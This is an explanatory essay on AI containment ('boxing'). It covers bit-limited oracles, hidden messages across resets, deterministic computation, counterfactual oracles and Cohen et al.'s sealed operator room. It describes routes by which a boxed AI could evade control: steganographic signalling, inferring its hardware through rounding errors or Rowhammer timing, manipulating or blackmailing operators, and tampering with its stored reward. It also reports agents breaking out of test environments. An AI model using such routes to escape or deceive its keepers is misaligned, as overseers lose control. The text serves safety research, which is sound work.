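But each fresh copy may come up with the same message, and a copy that can tell it is answering question 37 can send the 37th piece without remembering the other 36. Keepers who reset the oracle should therefore leave dates, serial numbers and references to earlier answers out of their questions. This makes long projects awkward, because the keepers have to explain the background again each time.

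### Why one bit can be enough

In their slides, Babcock and colleagues call limiting the AI to a few multiple-choice questions the strictest possible policy, because so few bits leave "no room to hide messages or tricks". This is largely true of hidden messages, but a trick may need only a few bits.

Schroeder de Witt points out that a few well-chosen bits can cause most of the damage. This applies to strategic programs, which reason about the effects of their messages. An ordinary program that leaks part of a customer's record doesn't select that part by how much damage it would cause.

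In his account, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver share too little knowledge to settle on a harmful fact without discussing it.
- The channel's remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could settle on.

Entropy here is the average number of bits needed to report a fact. For a yes-or-no fact that is true of a proportion *p* of people, it is

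*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

If one customer in 100 has a certain disease, *H* is about 0.08 bits. The third condition requires a channel that carries less than that per customer, but a single three-way answer can carry about 20 times as much. The condition is much easier to meet when the harm depends on a lot of information. If an attacker needs a complete design of 10,000 bits, limiting the channel to 158 bits keeps most of the design secret.

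Schroeder de Witt doubts that better monitoring will solve the problem as AI improves. He expects more capable overseers to get better mainly at finding and narrowing channels, while more capable agents get better at using the capacity that remains.

His argument concerns two cooperating parties, whereas a boxed AI may have no partner outside. Having no partner seems to meet the second condition, and it does protect against hidden messages. But the keepers themselves receive the permitted answer, know what it means and intend to act on it. If they ask whether a new vaccine is safe for everyone and the AI falsely replies "yes", that single bit could harm millions of people.

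Schroeder de Witt's sender can pick the most damaging fact from a whole record, but a lone oracle can only answer what its keepers ask. They might safely ask it a hundred questions about chess positions but not one about the vaccine, even though each answer carries the same number of bits. The argument therefore applies to a lone AI mainly as a reason to be careful about the questions and what follows from them.

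Before asking the AI a question, keepers can consider what would happen if they acted on a false answer. If a "yes" about the vaccine would lead only to another small trial, the AI's control over that one bit matters much less. Schroeder de Witt similarly suggests that designers may need to limit the harm when they can't close every channel.

The keepers also have to consider the answers together. If each answer chooses one of three next steps in a research programme, 100 answers select one of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible programmes. The keepers may have approved every step without considering the programme as a whole.

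### Keeping the AI ignorant

To attack through a permitted channel, an AI has to find a harmful output, which is difficult if it knows nothing about people, viruses or computers. *Side-channels*, a post on an online forum, argues that keepers can enforce this ignorance because keeping information out of a computation is much easier than keeping it in.

The argument depends on the difference between observing a computer from outside and learning about the outside world from within it. Someone outside can measure the computer's heat, sound or magnetic field. But if the AI is a pure mathematical function, its output depends only on its inputs. Adding two and three gives five whether the computer is in London or on Mars, so the AI couldn't use the result to work out where it is. Such an AI could learn about its surroundings only from what its keepers gave it.

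The post sets two conditions. The first is that the training data must reveal nothing about who built the AI or how our universe works. The same data should be just as likely to appear in a universe where silicon-based octopus minds built the AI and atoms behaved differently. Games of Go that the AI plays against itself meet this test. Simulations of randomly shaped objects obeying Newton's laws are more useful for engineering but somewhat riskier. Large collections of web pages or videos fail completely.

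The second condition is that the computation must be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. The AI therefore can't have a clock, a network connection or a source of randomness, and it needs error-correcting memory. Blockchain programs already must be deterministic, because many computers have to agree on the result. The graphics processors used in AI make this harder, but the post's author thinks a laboratory could manage it without a noticeable loss of speed.

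Readers objected that real computers are not pure functions. They round long numbers, for example, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, a computer working from left to right gets 0 for 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶, but 1 for 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1. If eight processor cores each add up part of a list, the rounding errors may reveal how they divided the work. An AI could use such clues to guess what kind of machine it was running on, and perhaps how to attack it.

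Another objection was that cosmic rays and other disturbances can change bits in memory. The author replied with figures from large computing clusters, where memory errors occur between 0.2 and 20 times per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took roughly one to three million device-hours. At those rates, a training run would average between 0.0002 and 0.06 errors. Even if an error occurred, it would be random, and the AI would learn almost nothing about life on Earth from it.

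This is a good answer about accidental errors, but an AI might also cause errors on purpose. One reader suggested that an AI without a clock could use Rowhammer as a crude timer, by inserting an instruction between its memory accesses and seeing how this changed the number of accesses needed to flip a bit. The reader claimed only that something similar might work, not that this particular attack would. Keepers would therefore need reliable hardware as well as carefully chosen data.

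A larger difficulty is that answering many useful questions requires the knowledge the keepers want to withhold. An AI that has seen only Go can't advise a government on vaccines or electricity. To ask for a drug that blocks a particular virus, the keepers would have to teach the AI some biochemistry, which it could also use to design something harmful. *Superintelligence 13* lists restricted information as a form of "stunting", Bostrom's term for limiting an AI's abilities. It adds that a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information.

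One participant in that reading group proposed a compromise, an AI that never learns about certain subjects, such as weapons, genetics or programming. The participant thought such an AI could still be an excellent service robot. Another replied that keeping an AI from understanding programming might be impossible, because the ability to analyse structures is probably part of general intelligence.

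Restricted knowledge therefore works best in mathematics, games and some kinds of engineering. In many of these subjects, keepers can also check the answers, so the AI's ignorance adds to a protection they already have. It helps much less with questions about human affairs, where answers are harder to check.

### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

If the AI has to be well informed, keepers can still try to remove its reason to choose a harmful output. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions has a reason to influence events, as in the bank example.

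Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if it expected nobody to read it. The design uses an occasional "erasure event":

- The oracle writes its answer, and a random device decides whether the keepers will see it.
- If they see it, the oracle's reward does not depend on whether the answer proves correct.
- If the device erases the answer, nobody reads it. An automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

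The oracle earns a reward for accuracy only when nobody has read its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen if its answer has no influence. It should answer "yes" about the bank only if it expects the bank to fail anyway.

The design also suits warnings, which are meant to prevent what they predict. Suppose an oracle predicts that a flood will kill 200 people, and the town evacuates in time. An ordinary oracle would lose its reward because the prediction was wrong, but a counterfactual oracle would not, because the flood would have killed 200 people if nobody had read the warning.

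This works only if the oracle's sole goal is the reward for the current question. Training might have given it some other goal, or it might care about later questions and use its current answer to influence them. It must also be unable to tamper with the random device or the scoring. If engineers sometimes recovered erased answers from a log, the oracle would again have a reason to manipulate its readers.

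The design limits keepers to questions whose right answers will become known even if nobody sees the oracle's answer. They can ask for the price of wheat next March, but they can't directly ask which of two new engines would work better unless somebody plans to build and test both anyway.

Erasures also have drawbacks. If the device erases one answer in 100, the oracle gets feedback on its accuracy only about once per 100 questions, and the erased answer might be the flood warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the imagined world the system uses to work out its answer. The keepers then read every real answer, but they rely on the system to model a situation that never occurs.

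A counterfactual oracle's design removes a reason for it to choose answers for their effects, but the answers can still do harm. An honest forecast, for example, may cause a panic.

### An operator sealed in with the AI

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proposes a design meant to remove the AI's motive to escape by putting a person in the box with it. The design uses reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to choose actions that bring high rewards. A sufficiently capable AI trained this way could get the highest rewards by taking control of the system that issues them, and it would have a reason to overpower anyone who might interfere.

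In the design, the AI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the session, and the AI gets nothing for the remaining steps. The AI tries to maximise its reward for the current session only. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the session is over and the AI has received all the reward it is trying to maximise.

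In Yudkowsky's games, the AI player won by persuading the gatekeeper to open the door, but this AI would lose the rest of its reward by doing so. The AI can remember earlier sessions and learn from them, unlike an oracle that is reset between sessions, because the design relies on its indifference to later ones.

The AI must also learn from experience that events outside cannot affect its reward. It could model its reward as whatever the operator enters, or as the number stored in the computer's memory. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the AI's experience fits both models. If it adopted the second, it might trick the operator into starting some process after leaving the room that would change the stored number.

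Cohen and colleagues therefore bias the AI against models that need a lot of memory to run during a session. Each extra bit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs five more bits starts with 1/100,000 of the weight. This should favour models in which the outside world stands still until the session ends, because they have less to keep track of.

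Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the AI eventually uses only "benign" models approaches one. In a benign model, nothing the AI causes outside the room can affect its reward for the current session. They also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the AI's actions in some sessions, but less and less often.

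The proofs hold only if one of the world models the AI considers is correct. The AI would have to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call the design "wildly intractable" but hope it will guide the design of practical systems.

The safety proof also assumes that an accurate model needs more memory if it includes the outside world's effects on reward. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared successful neural networks on ten simulated tasks with 2 to 24 variables. The networks' widest layers had 8 to 1,600 units, and larger tasks generally had larger networks. This support is only indirect because, as they acknowledge, they did not test the effect of adding an outside world to the same task.

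The guarantee also applies only in the long run. For the early sessions, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI will quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards. They expect the AI to learn this before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

In the proposed room, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage around it. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the job much safer than coal mining. They also ask whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, particles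 that pass through almost everything, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

Even a perfect room would not make the AI's answers correct. The AI has a reason to convince the operator, and being right helps it do that only as far as the operator can recognise a right answer. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because keepers can experiment until the answers improve. If a proposal is faulty, for instance, they can ask for the AI's next proposal and then, in another session, for the best argument against it. This is reasonable for ideas they can test safely. But a convincing wrong answer about a vaccine could still kill people, and an AI indifferent to the outside world has no reason to prevent that.

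They also propose putting two AIs in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question. Each would have a reason to expose the other's false arguments, and both would lose if the door opened early.

Cohen and colleagues worry more about blackmail. The AI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to cancel the threat afterwards. They reply that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This is a good reply if the operator recognises the danger and is willing to give up the session's results. It does not protect an operator who carries out a plan without knowing its purpose.

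### The cost of a safer box

In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues divided containment measures into three classes by the burden they impose. A light measure is about as burdensome as developing or using a software library. A medium one noticeably reduces the AI's performance or makes it harder to develop. A heavy one severely hinders the AI's performance, development or usefulness.

They class multiple-choice limits as heavy, calling them effective but very damaging to the AI's usefulness. They did not grade the other measures in the table, so those grades are based on their definitions.

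| Restriction | Premise it attacks | What the keepers give up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded figures and fixed reply times | Some permitted outputs are harmful | Fine detail and quick replies | Light |
| A few multiple-choice questions | Some permitted outputs are harmful | Explanations, designs and detailed plans | Heavy |
| Reset after each answer | The AI can find harmful outputs | Continuity between questions | Medium |
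| Training data that reveal nothing about our world | The AI can find harmful outputs | Advice on human affairs | Heavy for a general adviser |
| Counterfactual oracle | The AI has a reason to choose harmful outputs | Some answers, and questions that events will not settle | Medium |
| Sealed room | The AI has a reason to choose harmful outputs | Remote access and easy expansion | Heavy |

Babcock and colleagues thought that AI research in 2016 needed only light measures, and that developers were unlikely to adopt anything more. They did not expect light measures to be enough for AIs that had shown they could improve themselves. The agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 suggest that weak containment can fail before AI reaches that point. Babcock and colleagues saw an advantage in heavy measures because researchers might be able to prove them effective against particular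 weaknesses.

*Superintelligence 13* raises the objection that even a perfectly boxed AI will be overtaken by an unrestricted one as soon as some other developer is less careful. On this view, boxing, like slowing down AI research, gives people time to find a solution but is not one itself. A political scientist in the discussion complained that other participants wrote about what "we" should do, as if every developer would behave similarly. Rival states will not all take the same precautions, nor will competing agencies within one country.

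The guide also replies that a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its keepers' goals, or might at least help create a more stable situation. This is more plausible for some restrictions than others. An oracle limited to 100 three-way answers would probably lose a commercial race. It might still tell its keepers which of several approaches to AI safety deserved more research, though they would have to test that advice.

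The objection gives developers a reason to make containment cheap as well as strong. Babcock and colleagues argued for less burdensome measures because the existing proposals seemed too costly for competitive projects, and they recommended work on common standards. A rival is much more likely to install a free software library or follow an industry standard than to build a room with vacuum walls.
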